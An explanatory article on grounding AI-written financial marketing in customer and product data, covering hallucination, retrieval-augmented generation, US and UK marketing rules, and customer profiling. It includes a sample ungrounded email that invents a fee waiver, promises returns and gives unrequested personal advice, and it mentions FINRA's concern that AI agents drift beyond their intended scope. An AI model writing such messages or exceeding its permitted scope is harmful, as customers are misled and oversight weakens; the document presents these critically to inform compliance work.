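# Grounding AI-written financial marketing messages in customer and product data

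## What is a grounded marketing message, and what can go wrong in one?

A grounded marketing message is an offer that a language model writes from data a firm has supplied, rather than from what the model learned in training. For example, a bank that wants to offer an investment fund to one of its savers gives the model a few facts about the saver and the approved terms of the fund, and asks for a short email. Banks, brokers and lenders are interested in this because a language model can write a different message for every customer. FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, lists drafting marketing materials and tailoring content to customers among the common uses of generative AI at its member firms in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), though the most common use is summarising long documents.

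Such a message can misrepresent its sources, for example by stating a fee the firm does not charge. It can also break the rules on financial communications, even if every statement in it is true. Fixing one of these problems does not necessarily fix the other.

### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, based on the text so far, then picks one and adds it. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a 2026 guide for life scientists, describes two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict from a huge body of existing text, which runs up to a cutoff date and includes errors and outdated information. In the second, developers adjust the model to follow instructions, typically with the help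 of human ratings. The trained model produces a plausible continuation of the prompt, but the basic procedure does not include looking up facts.

This is why a model can write a fluent sentence that is false. Such errors are called hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example from finance in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In November 2025, they asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered with the name of a closed-end fund (a fund with a fixed number of shares) that trades on the New York Stock Exchange. All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots replied that it did not know.

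Their explanation starts from how often a fact turns up in the training text. Grammar recurs in every sentence, so a model learns it. A birthday that appears in one obituary follows no pattern that would let a model work it out. For a simplified world of arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit that is, roughly:

hallucination rate ≥ share of training facts that appear exactly once

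If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The second stage removes many of these errors. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the training text. A fund's cashback condition looks much more like a birthday than a capital, because one firm sets it and can change it at any time. If the offer began after the training cutoff date, the training text doesn't contain it at all.

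The second half of the explanation is how developers score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can't lower a model's score. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Both models are now old, and hallucination rates have fallen considerably since the early systems, but the incentive to guess remains. A request for a persuasive email probably also encourages guessing, because leaving the fee blank looks more like a failure than stating one confidently.

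### What grounding changes

Grounding puts the facts into the prompt, the text the model receives before it writes. The model can then copy a charge from the prompt instead of generating a plausible one. If a firm has too many documents to include in full, software searches them and adds only the relevant passages. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method by joining a text-writing model to a searchable index of Wikipedia.

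Lewis and colleagues separated two kinds of memory: the model's parameters, which are numbers fixed by training that nobody can easily inspect or edit, and the index, which people can read, correct and replace. The index appeals to banks mainly because when a fund's charge changes, staff can edit one record and the next message will use the new figure, with no retraining. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes RAG in finance as answering from a selected collection of documents instead of from trained parameters alone.

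In an early test, Lewis and colleagues had people compare 452 pairs of generated quiz questions. Each pair had one question from a RAG system and one from a similar model without retrieval. The raters found the RAG question more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other more factual in 7.1%.

But a model supplied with documents can still answer from what it learned in training. In one of the same paper's question-answering tests, the RAG system gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved documents contained it. This ability is a hazard for a bank, because the model can fill a gap in the product record with a charge that belongs to another fund. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that retrieval reduces hallucination, but that the usual scoring still rewards guessing when the search doesn't produce a confident answer. It adds that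 search may not help with errors that contradict the prompt. For example, a model can write 0.54% when the prompt contains the correct figure of 0.45%.

### From customer to message in five steps

A fictional bank wants to sell a fund to its savers. Its product record, the approved and dated statement of the fund's terms, contains the following.

| Field | Approved value |
|---|---|
| Fund charge | 0.45% a year |
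| Platform fee | 0.25% a year |
| Cashback | £100 |
| Cashback condition | £5,000 or more invested and kept for 12 months |
| Required warning | The value of investments can fall, and you may get back less than you put in. |

One customer has £12,400 in savings. If they invested all of it in the fund and the investment's value stayed the same, the two charges would total 0.70%, or £86.80, a year.

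Turning this record into an email takes five steps. They follow, with some simplification, the financial marketing design proposed in *Hybrid Intent-Aware Personalization with Machine Learning and RAG-Enabled Large Language Models* (Shanivendra, 2026).

1. The bank chooses the customer and the offer. In Shanivendra's design the language model has no part in this. A separate predictive model, which learns from account activity, picks the product, the channel, the time of sending and how personal the message should be. Here it picks the fund, by email.
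2. Software assembles the customer profile, a set of named fields about one person: savings of £12,400, chosen offer, channel. Some fields come straight from an account. Others are inferred attributes, meaning statistical guesses, such as a "high intent" label for someone whom the predictive model rates as ready to buy.
3. The system retrieves product terms and rules. It turns the profile into a search query and fetches the product record, together with any guidance on wording. Shanivendra's store holds product descriptions, compliance constraints and messaging guidelines.
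4. The language model writes. Its prompt contains the profile, the retrieved text and an instruction to use nothing else, and Shanivendra also requires it to cite the passages it used. Sums are a job for ordinary software. Mao and colleagues favour designs in which the model handles the language and a calculator or database does the arithmetic, so the £86.80 would reach the prompt as a finished figure.
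5. The bank checks the draft and sends it. A program, a second model or a human reviewer compares the text with the record and the rules, then approves, corrects or blocks it. FINRA suggests that firms consider human review of outputs, and that they keep logs of prompts and outputs and track which version of the model they used.

Shanivendra's test provides only limited evidence that such a system works. Its 35,000 customers were synthetic. Over 400 requests, 98.5% of the messages contained a citation, and the citations matched the retrieved text 96.5% of the time. These figures show how reliably the system attaches citations, but a sentence can cite the right passage and still distort it. None of the reported measures counted misleading claims or unapproved advice.

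### Two drafts of the same offer

Suppose first that a marketer skips the third step. The marketer asks a model for a short, persuasive email offering the bank's fund to a customer with £12,400 in savings, and supplies neither the product record nor any rules. The draft might read:

> Your savings could be earning more. Our fund offers steady returns that beat inflation, and there are no fees in your first year. You should move your £12,400 today.

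The message reads well but fails in three ways. "No fees in your first year" is an invented term. The bank charges 0.70% from the start, and the model added an introductory offer of the kind common in financial advertisements. "Steady returns that beat inflation" is a misleading claim because it encourages the customer to count on a result that nobody can promise. "You should move your £12,400" is unapproved advice because it tells a particular customer what to do with a specific sum, and nobody has asked whether the customer has debts, needs the money soon or could bear a loss.

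With the profile and the product record in the prompt, the draft might read:

> You can invest in our fund from your account. The fund charge is 0.45% a year and the platform fee is 0.25% a year. On £12,400, that would be £86.80 a year in total. If you invest £5,000 or more and keep it invested for 12 months, we will pay you £100 cashback. The value of investments can fall, and you may get back less than you put in.

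This email is duller, but a reviewer can trace each charge, the cashback and its condition to a line in the record and redo the one calculation. The warning uses the approved wording. The model also left out any statement about returns, which nothing in the record would support.

### One sentence, many customers

An adviser who misremembers a fee misleads one customer, but a message system can repeat the same mistake across a whole campaign. Nordqvist (2026), in *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing*, describes two field experiments at a bank that involved about 330,000 customers. The bank used "digital twins", models that approximate how a customer might respond, to help choose how to present credit card and payroll transfer offers. If one message in a thousand in a campaign of that size contained an invented fee waiver, about 330 people would receive it. If the mistake were in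 the product record itself, every customer could receive it, even though each message matched its source.

Wording each message individually also makes review harder. A compliance officer can read and approve a single template, but can only sample from 330,000 separate texts. If one message in a thousand is bad, a random sample of 200 would contain no bad messages about 82% of the time.

Firms have a commercial reason to accept that difficulty, though the size of the reward is uncertain. Nordqvist reports that conversions (customers who took up the offer) rose by 6% for credit cards and 25% for payroll transfers compared with the bank's usual approach. The credit card result was only marginally significant. The personalised group also received more varied messages, which may account for part of the gain. The consultancy Oliver Wyman paid for the underlying study and employs its first 12 authors.

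### When every figure is correct

The invented fee waiver does not match the product record. Anyone with the record can check this quickly, and in principle a program can too.

The misleading claim is harder to catch this way. In the example it also lacks support, because the record contains no performance figures. But suppose the bank adds five years of past returns, and the fund rose steadily and beat inflation in each of them. The data now supports the sentence, but a customer may still read it as a promise about the sixth year. A model could also easily write this line from the record as it stands: "Your £100 cashback more than covers your first year's charges." That is correct for someone who invests £12,400 and keeps it there for 12 months, since the charges come to £86.80. But it draws attention to a gain of £13.20 and away from the possibility of losing far more in the market.

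A message can also give unapproved advice when all its figures are correct, as in "you should move your £12,400" sent to a customer with exactly that balance. Grounding may make this failure more likely, because a detailed profile gives the model more material for sentences that sound like personal advice.

FINRA includes both faults when it defines hallucination as output that is "inaccurate or misleading, yet is presented as factual information". A supervisor has good reason to worry about both, but the definition is too broad for someone building or testing a system, because comparing a message with the product record finds inaccurate statements and can miss misleading ones. Even the grounded draft raises a question that can't be settled from the product record. It illustrates the charges with the customer's own balance, and whether that is a helpful example or the beginning of a personal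 recommendation depends on the rules.

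## What do the rules require of these messages?

The rules depend on who sends the message and what product it promotes. A US broker offering a fund, a US bank offering a loan, and a UK bank each follow a different rulebook. All of these rulebooks prohibit misleading statements, require further disclosures when a message uses certain phrases, and hold the firm responsible for the text, whether a person or a model wrote it.

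### US brokers: FINRA Rule 2210

FINRA's members are broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. FINRA's rule on what they write to investors, *2210. Communications with the Public*, sorts written messages into three classes by audience.

| Class | Who receives it | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within any 30 calendar days | A registered principal approves it before use |
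| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30 calendar days | The firm supervises it, but need not read every item before sending |
| Institutional communication | Only institutional investors, such as other brokers or large pension plans | A principal reviews it under written procedures, not necessarily before use |

A retail investor is anyone who isn't an institutional investor, and a registered principal is a supervisor with the right FINRA qualification. General market commentary can go out without the principal's prior approval, because it neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products. An offer promotes a product, so this exception doesn't cover it.

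Individually worded messages fit these classes badly. A broker who sends 10,000 customers the same email has made one retail communication, which needs one approval. But if a model writes a different email for each customer, each text reaches only one person and, on a literal reading, could be correspondence. The definitions don't specify how much two texts must differ to count as separate communications. A cautious broker would probably treat the whole campaign as retail, since every message sells the same product to a large audience. The principal would then have to read every message, and at one minute each, 330,000 messages (about the number of customers in the bank experiments that Nordqvist describes) would take 5,500 hours, or more than two and a half years of 40-hour weeks.

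FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), published in July, proposes to drop the requirement that a principal approve every retail communication in advance. Each firm would instead write procedures for deciding, based on risk, which categories need approval. FINRA gives the speed and volume of AI-generated text as one of its reasons.

The proposal may help less with personalised offers than it first appears to. Firms would consider eight risk factors, including whether a message is tailored to a specific audience or individual, whether it recommends or promotes a product, and whether it contains performance data. A personalised fund offer meets at least the first two. The comment period closed on 11 September 2026, and the approval requirement still applies for now.

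#### What the text itself must do

The proposal would not change Rule 2210's general content standards, which apply to all three classes. A message must be fair and balanced and give the reader a sound basis for evaluating the facts. It may not leave out a material fact if that would make the message misleading in context. The rule also prohibits any "false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading" claim and any prediction of performance or suggestion that past performance will recur.

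If the fictional bank were a US broker, "steady returns that beat inflation" would break the rule as both a promise and a prediction. It would still break the rule if the product record included five years of accurate returns, because the message can't imply that past returns will be repeated. "Your £100 cashback more than covers your first year's charges" is a less obvious case because it makes no prediction, but it would probably fail the requirement for balance because it leaves out the risk of loss.

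A model can also break the rule by copying a correct figure without the required disclosures. For example, FINRA explains in its FAQ on the rule that a firm may show a fund's expenses after a temporary fee waiver, but the message must disclose whether the waiver is voluntary or contractual and how long it lasts if there is a time limit. The firm can't fix a misleading email by adding a link, because it may link to extra detail only if the email is fair and balanced by itself.

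The ban on predictions loosened slightly in October 2026, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA, approved a new exception for projected performance and targeted returns. As Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, reports, the exception has three conditions:

- The firm needs written policies designed to make the communication relevant to the likely finances and objectives of its audience.
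- The audience must receive enough information to understand the assumptions, risks and limitations behind the projection.
- The firm must keep records of where the projection came from.

FINRA expects firms to send such material only to investors with the resources and expertise to evaluate it, and the exception generally excludes mass retail audiences. So a fund email to ordinary savers still can't contain a forecast, even one the bank's analysts have approved and stored in the product record.

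#### FINRA's position on AI-written text

FINRA first addressed AI authorship directly in May 2024, in two additions to those frequently asked questions. In its answer to Question D.8, FINRA says a firm is responsible for communications it creates with AI. That responsibility covers supervision and record-keeping as well as content. In its answer to Question B.4, FINRA says chatbot messages can fall into any of the three classes, depending on their nature and how many people receive them.

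A month later, FINRA repeated the point to all its members in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (Regulatory Notice 24-09, 2024). The notice created no new requirements. It describes the existing rules as technology neutral and applies them equally to tools a firm builds and tools it buys, including AI features in a vendor's product. A broker who uses the "write with AI" button in its email software is therefore still responsible for the message.

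FINRA's annual oversight reports suggest how firms can put this position into practice. *GenAI*, the generative AI chapter of the 2026 report, recommends testing a model for privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy, and warns that a model may misinterpret rules or produce inaccurate client data. According to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, 25% of member firms report using generative AI in the 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, twice the share of a year earlier. That figure covers every use, and the most common use in the 2026 report was summarising documents, so the share of firms using AI to write to customers is probably well below a quarter.

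The 2027 report also singles out AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. FINRA is concerned that they can drift beyond their intended scope and compound hallucinated errors. It suggests narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. A marketing system that picks the customer, writes the offer and sends it without review would come close to being such an agent.

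#### How often ordinary marketing fails

Firms must file some retail communications with FINRA, including most advertisements for specific funds, and FINRA's staff check them against the standards. In the results for 2023 to 2025, which appear in the July notice, 10% of the 172,898 communications filed after first use were noncompliant, compared with 24% of the 4,501 filed before first use. Most of the noncompliant communications filed before first use came from brokers in their first year, who filed 1,295 communications, 69% of them noncompliant.

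A principal had to approve each of these texts before the firm filed it. Filed communications aren't a random sample of broker marketing, and the figures don't separate serious faults from small ones or show how many of the texts a model helped to write. Still, they show that many breaches remain after a qualified person approves a text, which makes them a useful reference point for any claim about AI-written messages. FINRA took 15 business days on average in 2025 to review a communication filed after first use, and by then customers might already have acted on it.

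### US banks and lenders

Rule 2210 doesn't cover a bank's own loans and deposits. Those fall under the Federal Trade Commission Act and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which prohibit deceptive practices. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably and if it is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's decision. Regulators judge the overall impression, so a correct sentence in small print doesn't necessarily cure a misleading headline. If a firm aims a message at a particular group, regulators consider how a reasonable member of that group would read it. This matters for a system that selects people by an inferred attribute such as "likely to want a loan", because some of them may be short of money and inclined to read "pre-selected" as "approved".

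Two sets of more mechanical rules sit on top of this general standard. Regulation Z implements the Truth in Lending Act and covers advertising for consumer credit. A lender may advertise only terms that it actually offers, so a model that invents an attractive rate has broken the rule as well as made a factual error. If the message gives a rate, it must express the rate as an "annual percentage rate" (APR), which includes certain fees as well as interest. For loans with a fixed schedule, some details also act as triggers:

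- the amount or percentage of a down payment
- the number of payments or the length of the loan
- the amount of any payment
- the amount of any finance charge, which is the cost of the credit in dollars

If a message includes one of these, it must also state any down payment, the full repayment terms, and the APR, including whether the APR can rise.

Suppose a bank offers a $10,000 personal loan over five years at an APR of 9.5%, with no fees. The monthly payment is $210.02. A model asked for a short, friendly text message might write "Borrow $10,000 for just $210.02 a month." This is true and matches the product record, but it is unlawful as written because stating the payment amount triggers disclosures that the message doesn't contain. Adding "60 monthly payments, 9.5% annual percentage rate" would supply them. Credit cards have a different list of triggers, which includes some negative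 statements, such as "No annual fee."

Regulation Z's advertising rules exempt direct personal contact, such as a cost estimate that a loan officer prepares for one borrower. Emails in a marketing campaign probably don't qualify, even if each is written individually, because a campaign is an organised solicitation of business. Under the official interpretation of the rule, letters to customers count as advertising when they are part of such a solicitation.

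Regulation DD, which implements the Truth in Savings Act, works in a similar way for deposit accounts at banks. If an advertisement gives a rate of return, it must express it as an "annual percentage yield", a figure that takes compounding into account. The yield then triggers further details where they apply:

- whether the rate can change
- how long the bank will offer it
- the minimum balance needed to earn it and the minimum opening deposit
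- the fact that fees could reduce earnings
- for fixed-term accounts, the term and the penalty for early withdrawal

Mentioning a cash bonus also triggers disclosures, so a bank that offers $100 for opening a savings account has to state the yield, any minimum balance or time requirement, and when it will pay the bonus. The regulation also bars a bank from describing an account as "free" if it may charge a maintenance or activity fee, and from calling interest "profit".

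### The UK and the EU

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates most financial marketing in the UK. A message that invites or induces someone to invest or borrow is a financial promotion. Under section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business may generally send one only if it is authorised or an authorised firm has approved the content. Since February 2024, most firms that approve promotions for unauthorised businesses have needed a specific FCA permission. Like the American principal, these firms approve particular content, but a model can produce new content for every recipient. In May 2026, the FCA published findings on firms that approve promotions, and it also reviewed consumer credit promotions that year.

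The central requirement is that a promotion be "fair, clear and not misleading". More specific rules apply to each product. An investment promotion that emphasises benefits must also give a fair and prominent indication of the risks, and one that shows past performance must warn that it isn't a reliable guide to the future. Consumer credit rules have triggers much like those in Regulation Z. If a promotion names an interest rate or an amount relating to the cost of credit, the lender must add a representative example, which includes a representative APR. The lender must reasonably expect at least 51% of the resulting agreements to have that APR or a lower one. A personalised message such as "Your rate is 6.9%" may be correct for the customer who reads it, but it names an interest rate, so the lender will normally still need the example.

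The Consumer Duty, which took effect for products on sale in July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, so it covers more than the wording of a message. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA clarifies expectations on the consumer duty* (2026) summarises the three rules beneath that principle: firms must act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. Four outcomes cover the design of products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and support. The most relevant outcome for a marketing message is consumer understanding. The message must be likely to make sense to its recipients, and firms should test important communications where appropriate.

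The FCA published a review of how firms handle consumer understanding on 13 March 2026. Financial promotions were one of its five areas, according to TLT's *FCA publishes consumer understanding good practice and areas for improvement*. Financial Institutions News reports that the FCA found weak evidence that testing had happened, too little testing with different groups of customers, and no follow-up on whether changes had worked. The FCA approved of plain language and of placing essential information first. It also approved of "positive frictions", deliberate steps that slow a customer down before a decision, whereas a message such as "You should move your £12,400 today" urges the customer to act quickly.

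Testing is the hardest part of the Duty to meet with individually written messages, because a firm can test only a sample of them on customers and would have to argue that the rest are similar. The FCA's examples don't create new requirements (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA publishes good practice and areas for improvement*, 2026), but the FCA wants firms to compare their own practice with them.

The FCA has also published the examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI that it had promised. They appear in FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), dated 19 October 2026 and updated on 1 December, and come from supervision, contact with industry and the FCA's AI Lab, which includes a programme for testing AI systems in live conditions. The examples are meant to help firms apply the existing framework to AI, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).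 The consultancy Broadstone drew a similar lesson on the day of publication, in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*. The UK position therefore resembles FINRA's, with AI-written marketing subject to the ordinary rules rather than a separate rulebook.

That could change. The FCA's board asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to examine how AI might transform retail finance by 2030 and beyond. FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), published on 6 July, draws on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers and reports that one in five UK adults are already open to AI making decisions for them. The first of its seven recommendations is to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter", the line between activities that need authorisation and those that don't. Another is to monitor the move to autonomous models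 and adapt the rules to it. These are proposals to the FCA's board, so they don't change what a message must contain today.

The EU directive known as MiFID II requires information to clients to be fair, clear and not misleading. The UK uses the same phrase for investment marketing because its rules grew out of EU ones. MiFID II also requires marketing to be identifiable as marketing. For loans, a revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. It requires credit advertising to carry a prominent warning such as "Caution! Borrowing money costs money", and it requires lenders to tell consumers when a personalised offer is based on automated processing of their personal data. Data protection and discrimination law also limit which data a firm may use.

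### When information becomes advice

The fund email in the first section used the customer's balance to illustrate the charges. This can count as giving advice, depending on what else the message contains.

In the United States, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest applies when a broker recommends a security or an investment strategy to a retail customer. FINRA notes that it applies equally when the broker uses AI to make the recommendation. To decide whether a message is a recommendation, the SEC asks whether a reasonable person could see it as a "call to action" and whether it would influence an investor to trade a particular security, rather than applying a sharp definition. The more closely the firm tailors a message to one customer, the more likely it is to count. The broker needs a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given facts such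 as their other investments, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk. A profile with only a savings balance, a chosen offer and a channel can't provide that basis.

In the UK, the question is usually whether the firm has made a personal recommendation. It has done so if it recommends that a particular person take a step such as buying a specific investment, and if it either presents the step as suitable for that person or bases it on their circumstances. Three versions of one sentence show how this works:

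- "On £12,400, the charges would be £86.80 a year." This uses the customer's circumstances but recommends nothing, so it is probably information.
- "With £12,400 in savings, you are well placed to invest in our fund." This is close to the line, and many compliance officers would refuse it.
- "Because you have £12,400 in savings, our fund is right for you." This is a personal recommendation.

Only the opinion attached to the balance changes, and neither the account data nor the product record contains an opinion to compare it with.

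The phrase "we've picked this for you", common in ordinary retail marketing, is particularly suspect here. It suggests that somebody considered whether the fund would suit the customer. It may be literally true, since a predictive model picked the fund for this customer, but the model did so by estimating how likely they were to buy.

Since April 2026, UK firms have had a middle option called targeted support. A firm with the right FCA permission can suggest a pension or investment product to a group of consumers who share certain characteristics, without fully assessing each person. For example, it might prepare a suggestion for everyone with substantial cash savings, no expensive debts and no need for the money in the next few years. The firm must design the group and the suggestion in advance, and must make clear to customers that the suggestion isn't individual advice. A language model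 could presumably help word the suggestion, but if it added reasons drawn from one customer's account, the suggestion could become a personal recommendation.

The boundary also depends on the product. Regulation Best Interest covers securities, so a US bank that urges a customer to take out a personal loan is subject to the law on deception instead. In the UK, recommending an ordinary personal loan doesn't generally count as investment advice, but telling someone to pay off their credit cards with that loan may count as debt counselling, which is a separate regulated activity.

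### Which duties can software check?

Some of these duties depend only on whether particular words or figures are present, so ordinary software can check them with certainty if it has the right list. Under the trigger rules, for example, a US loan message that contains a monthly payment must also contain an APR. Software can only partly check other duties from the text. It can count the sentences about benefits and about risks, but one vivid benefit can influence a customer more than three dull warnings. The remaining duties depend on how a customer would understand the whole message, or on facts about the customer that the message doesn't contain. A language model can produce an assessment of these, but the firm still has to decide whether to rely on it.

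| How far software can check | Duty | What the check involves |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | The required warning is present | Compare the text with the approved wording |
| Exactly | Rates, fees and conditions are correct | Compare each stated value with the product record |
| Exactly | Triggered disclosures are present | If a payment, yield or bonus appears, look for the items it triggers |
| Exactly | The rate has the right label | Look for "annual percentage rate" or "annual percentage yield" |
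| Exactly | A principal has approved a US retail communication | Look for the approval and its date in the firm's records |
| Roughly | Benefits and risks are in balance | Compare their number, length and position |
| Roughly | The message makes no promise or prediction about returns | Search for forecasts and words such as "steady" or "guaranteed" |
| Roughly | The warning is prominent | Measure its size and position on the screen |
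| Roughly | Customers are likely to understand the message | Score reading difficulty, then test samples with customers |
| Needs judgement | The overall impression is not misleading | Consider how a reasonable recipient would read the whole message |
| Needs judgement | No material fact is missing | Decide what matters in this context, beyond the listed disclosures |
| Needs judgement | The message is not an unapproved personal recommendation | Weigh its tone, its tailoring and any call to action |
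| Needs judgement | A recommendation is suitable for the customer | Assess needs and circumstances that the profile may not include |
| Needs judgement | The firm avoids foreseeable harm | Consider what customers are likely to do after reading it |

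## How does customer data become the model's input?

A bank has far more data about a saver than a marketing email needs, so its systems have to reduce account records, browsing history and statistical guesses to the few fields of the customer profile. If one of these fields is wrong, a model that copies it will write a false message.

### Why a separate model chooses the offer

In Shanivendra's design, a separate predictive model decides what to sell, and the language model only writes the message. A bank could instead give the language model a customer's whole history and have it make that decision too.

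This division makes the decisions easier to test and control. The predictive model chooses from a fixed list, so the bank can compare its choices with what customers later did, and can limit the list to products it may sell. An auditor can also look up which option the model chose. Shanivendra argues that language models can't reliably infer what customers intend without this kind of guidance. But because the list is fixed, the bank has to retrain the model whenever it adds a product or channel.

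Cost can also limit how much customer data a language model reads directly. Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito (2026), in *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"*, describe a profiling system at a major Japanese bank with tens of millions of customers. They estimate that having a language model read every customer's history once would cost between $10,000 and $100,000, and the bank would have to repeat this as histories changed. Their system instead asks a language model to interpret about 50,000 common payment patterns, such as a payment to a music school, and applies each interpretation to every customer who fits the pattern. The profile used to write a marketing email may therefore already contain another language model's interpretations.

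### From six months of behaviour to four decisions

For each customer, Shanivendra's predictive model receives static attributes, including age, income, region, length of relationship with the bank and products held. It also receives six monthly records of behaviour, which cover logins, visits to product pages, card spending, balances and missed payments.

The model also receives two inferred attributes. One is the customer's segment, a long-term type such as "rate-sensitive saver". The other is an intent state, the customer's current readiness to buy: browsing, consideration, high intent, dormant or at risk of leaving.

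A neural network reads the six months as a sequence and learns to give more weight to the informative ones, such as a month with a burst of visits to the investment pages. It combines the result with the static attributes, segment and intent, and makes a four-part decision for customer *i*:

yᵢ = (yᵢᵖ, yᵢᶜ, yᵢᵗ, yᵢˡ)

The four parts are the product (p), the channel (c), the timing (t) and the level of personalisation (l). Training adjusts the network to make the sum of four errors as small as possible:

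L = Lᵖ + Lᶜ + Lᵗ + Lˡ

Each term is a cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct option. If the network gives the correct product a probability of 0.9, the correct channel 0.6, the correct timing 0.8 and the correct level 0.95, the losses are 0.11, 0.51, 0.22 and 0.05, for a total of 0.89. More than half of the total comes from the channel, so training corrects that prediction most strongly.

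Software then puts the four decisions, the segment and the intent state into a profile and builds a search query from them. For the fictional bank's saver, the query might combine "investment fund", "email" and "high intent". The language model receives these labels rather than the account records behind them, so nearly all the customer information it receives in this design is predicted or inferred.

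#### What the decision scores show

Shanivendra scored the decisions with macro-F1. An option's F1 score combines how often the model was right when it chose that option with how often it chose that option when it should have. Macro-F1 averages these scores so that rare options count as much as common ones, and a perfect score is 1. The full model scored 0.94 overall on customers it had not seen in training, with scores for individual decisions ranging from 0.89 for the channel to 0.98 for the level of personalisation.

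A version that saw only the static attributes and the latest month scored 0.64. When Shanivendra shuffled the months at test time, the full model's score fell to 0.67, which suggests that it relied heavily on their order. Removing either segment or intent lowered the score by only about 0.02. According to the paper's text, removing intent hurts the product and timing decisions most, but in its reported scores the channel decision falls most, so these small differences deserve little weight.

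The customers are synthetic, so the correct answers are too. Shanivendra's program gave each customer a segment, moved them between intent states with set probabilities, and generated a "correct" product, channel, timing and level for each month. The predictive model then learned to reproduce those answers, so its score of 0.94 shows that it recovered most of the patterns built into the program. It doesn't show that real savers would want the fund, much less that it would suit them.

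### A profile for the fund offer

The fictional bank's email includes the customer's balance, so the customer's profile needs some account data as well as decisions. The profile also needs to record where each field came from and what the bank may do with it.

| Field | Value | Type | Source | Date | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reference | C-20417 | Observed | Customer database | 1 Dec 2026 | Match records; never print |
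| Savings balance | £12,400 | Observed | Account ledger | 1 Dec 2026 | Illustrate charges; refresh before sending |
| Email marketing | Allowed | Observed | Customer's own settings | 14 Mar 2026 | Decide whether to send; recheck on the day |
| Fund eligibility | Eligible | Rule result | Eligibility rules | 1 Dec 2026 | Block the offer if the result changes |
| Chosen offer | Fund | Decision | Predictive model | 1 Dec 2026 | Select the product record |
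| Channel and timing | Email, morning | Decision | Predictive model | 1 Dec 2026 | Schedule the message |
| Intent | High | Inferred | Predictive model | 30 Nov 2026 | Help choose the offer; keep out of the prompt |
| Life event | Planning to retire (score 0.45) | Inferred | Payment analysis | 30 Nov 2026 | None in this campaign |

An observed field comes from a record of something that happened, such as a ledger entry or a choice the customer made. It can be out of date or belong to somebody else, but the bank can check it. An inferred attribute is a guess, and the bank often has no record that would confirm it. The chosen offer is based on a guess about what the customer will buy, but the bank knows which offer it chose. The bank can therefore safely write "We're writing about our fund", but not "we know you've been looking for an investment".

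Software has to enforce the last column by removing fields before it builds the prompt, because telling the model to ignore a field is less reliable. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that remember their users, found that models rely too heavily on stored personal facts, even irrelevant ones. *PersistBench* (2026) found that such facts often appeared in unrelated answers, and concluded that the most effective remedy is not to store or reuse unsuitable facts.

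### How reliable are the guesses?

A firm may try to infer a lot about its customers. The Japanese bank's system has 149 tags, including "post-retirement asset and inheritance planning", and marketing staff can search for customers who match a description in ordinary language. Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested the method on the Amazon purchases of 3,781 people who had also answered a survey, but they don't report how often the tags are right for the bank's own customers.

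The system's accuracy was measured with AUC, the chance that it ranks a random person who has an attribute above a random person who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. The system scored 0.78 for becoming pregnant and 0.74 for having a child, both of which lead to distinctive purchases. It scored 0.52 for losing a job and 0.57 for divorce, neither clearly better than chance. Giving the language model the full purchase history didn't help with either. Bank payments may reveal a lost salary better than shopping does. Detecting job loss and divorce matters because they are the events most likely to make an investment offer unwelcome.

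The system attaches a score to each guess, but the prompt may omit the score. In one example from the bank, the system guessed "busy dual-income parent" from a payment to a household-services company, with a score of about 0.45. A language model that receives only the words cannot tell this guess from an observed fact, and may write "as a busy working parent". Even if the prompt included the score, it would be hard to use, because the researchers don't claim that it is an accurate probability.

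The language model can also add claims about the customer that are not in the data. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set them six personalised tasks. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the person were stereotypes or inventions. By task, the rate was 27% for choosing a birthday gift, 48% for a letter of recommendation and 58% for describing the person's home. A language model judged the claims, and it agreed with a human annotator on 95% of a sample of 400.

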